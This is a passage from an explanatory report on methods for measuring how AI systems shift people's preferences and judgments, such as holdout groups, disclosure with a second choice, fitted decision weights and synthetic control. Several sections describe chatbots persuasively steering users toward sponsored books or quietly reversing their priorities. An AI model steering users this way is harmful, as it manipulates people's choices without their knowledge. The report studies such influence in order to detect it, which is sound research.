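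In the second experiment, 58% of participants who had used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes. In the third, in which everyone used it at some point, 80.7% did. Noticing the errors evidently didn't keep them out of participants' own judgments. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought the errors had affected their later answers, so the experiments don't show how many were aware of the effect.

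Some of the remaining errors may come from inattention rather than a changed judgment. Vicente and Matute point out that people who had stopped looking closely at the images may have needed time to start again. A longer second stage would help separate these explanations, because inattention should pass as people get used to working alone. A change in how they judged the images should last longer, although it could fade too.

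*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning can reduce this kind of inherited bias. Warnings about biased writing assistants, however, had no effect. One likely reason for the difference is that people looking at the cells had a simple rule to check the AI's answers against.

The same test would work for preferences. A company could turn off Nora's recommendations for a month and see which books she chooses from a plain list. It would have to compare her with people who never had the recommendations, because her taste might have changed over that time anyway.

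### Telling people and letting them choose again

Researchers can also tell people exactly how a system influenced them and then offer the choice again. If Nora gives up the biography when she learns that a publisher paid for the praise, her second choice shows an objection she couldn't have raised before.

Some people will change their choice because of the announcement itself, whether or not the system steered them. In the e-book experiment, the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first hardly influenced which books people chose. When Salvi and colleagues told its users about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book still fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 points among users of the persuading chatbots. Much of the drop among users of the persuading chatbots may therefore have been a reaction to learning about the sponsorship.

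The right comparison is therefore a group that gets the same announcement without having been steered, but researchers can't always create one honestly. For example, they would be lying if they told people that a publisher had paid for praise when it hadn't. Instead, they can sponsor books in every group but promote them more strongly in some, as Salvi and colleagues did.

This test measures which influences people reject once they know about them, and those are only some of the influences that shifted their preferences. It misses shifts that have changed what people object to, as well as people who stick with their choice out of pride.

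### Decision weights over time

Repeated choices can reveal a shift in preferences that a person doesn't report. Suppose a chatbot reverses Nora's priorities for kettles. She could describe her new priorities accurately without knowing that they had changed. Researchers could detect the reversal by having her choose between many pairs of kettles before and after using the chatbot, and estimating from each set of choices how much weight she gives each feature. A change in a single choice wouldn't show which weights had changed. To test whether the chatbot caused the shift, the researchers would compare her with people who chose between the same pairs but never used it.

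The weights come from a limited number of choices, so they are only estimates. Suppose each estimate of the weight Nora gives price has a standard error of 0.15, meaning that it typically misses by about that much. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is:

0.15 × √2 ≈ 0.21

If her estimated weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the change is less than one and a half times this error, so it could easily be noise. The error in the average change across 400 people is only 0.21 / √400, or about 0.01. Researchers can therefore use the same data to show that a chatbot changed its users' priorities on average, even though they can learn little about whether it changed Nora's.

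*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found a similar pattern in what people reward in AI systems' answers. People differed from one another in stable ways, but the estimates for any one person were hard to reproduce from short records of their choices.

The source of the choices also matters. If researchers use Nora's actual purchases through the chatbot, they may confuse what she wants with what it showed her. If the chatbot stops showing cheap kettles, she will seem not to care about price. Researchers also can't separate the weight she gives quality from the weight she gives price when good kettles are always expensive. A fixed set of test choices, with features that vary separately, avoids both problems but takes more of people's time. Even an accurately measured change in weights can reflect a new belief, such as that cheap kettles break within a year, rather than a change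 in what Nora values.

### Modeling what would have happened

When a system reaches everyone at about the same time, researchers can't set up a holdout group, so they have to estimate what would have happened without the system.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tracked how often people said words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous". They analyzed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, after screening out scripted speech. They estimated how common the words would have been without ChatGPT using synthetic control, a method that builds a comparison from a weighted mix of cases that had followed the same path in the past. Compared with this estimate, use of the words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release.

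The method can be applied to preferences as well. Suppose every library user in Nora's city gets the reading app at once, and over the next year biographies rise from 20% of loans to 26%. For the previous five years, the average of two other cities without the app had matched hers almost exactly. If that average rises to 24% in the same year, perhaps because of a popular film about a musician, the estimated effect of the app is:

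26 − 24 = 2 percentage points

The estimate would be wrong if something else had happened only in Nora's city, such as a visit from a famous biographer, or if the other cities had started to use similar apps. The second problem is serious for a product as widespread as ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with 496 people, in which a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to use its words themselves. This makes the explanation more believable, but it can't confirm the size of the change outside the experiment.

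The training penalties that Carroll and colleagues tested also depend on a model of how tastes would have developed. A developer who used such a model with real people would have to check its predictions against a holdout group periodically.

### What these measures leave out

All of these methods work best for groups. If a chatbot shifts half its users one point toward a policy and the other half one point away from it, the average shift is zero even though everyone's opinion has changed. Researchers can look for such opposing shifts by checking whether opinions have spread out, or by analyzing people with different starting views separately. Neither method shows what happened to an individual such as Nora.

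To test a single person, researchers could turn the system on and off on randomly chosen days and compare the person's choices. This would work only if the influence disappeared overnight, because a lasting change in taste would also affect choices on the days without the system.

Results from one group may not hold for another. In the DeepMind test, 22 of the 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or the US showed a detectable difference in how people responded.

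A measured shift also isn't necessarily bad. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* acknowledges that the opinion changes in its experiment could reflect either careful thinking or unwanted steering by the AI. Stray and colleagues set out to shift people's attitudes and considered less hostility an improvement, but they accept that algorithms designed to change attitudes raise serious ethical questions. Their experiment would have detected an increase in hostility just as well.

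Finally, some people have to go without the system or use a harmful version of it. Withholding a recommendation feature from a few thousand people does little harm, but withholding a useful medical assistant might hurt them. DeepMind's researchers consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they used invented funds and supplements. As a result, they can't say how people would respond if their savings or health were at stake.

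Asking for consent protects participants but can distort the results. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, describe how this could happen when companies ask to use people's behavior to train AI. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people may behave differently once they know about the training. Similarly, people in an experiment on steering may watch out for AI influence if they know a researcher is studying it. A company that experiments on its users without telling them avoids this problem but denies them the choice of whether to take part.

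| Measure | What researchers compare | What it can detect | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | People with and without the system | The average shift, whether or not anyone notices | People dropping out or using similar systems |
| Preferences recorded in advance | Changes in both groups | Smaller shifts, and which kinds of people moved | Memory of the first answer, or a new use of the scale |
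| Choices with real stakes | Choices in both groups | Shifts that affect what people do | False beliefs, or stakes too low to matter |
| Choices after the AI is gone | Former users and people who never used it | Changes that last without the AI | Inattention, or a shift that has already faded |
| Disclosure and a second choice | Changes of mind among people steered more and less | Influence that people reject once they know | Reactions to the announcement itself |
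| Fitted decision weights | Changes in weights in both groups | New priorities | Too few choices, or features that always go together |
| Modeled drift | What happened and what the model predicts | Shifts that reach everyone at once | Other events at the same time |
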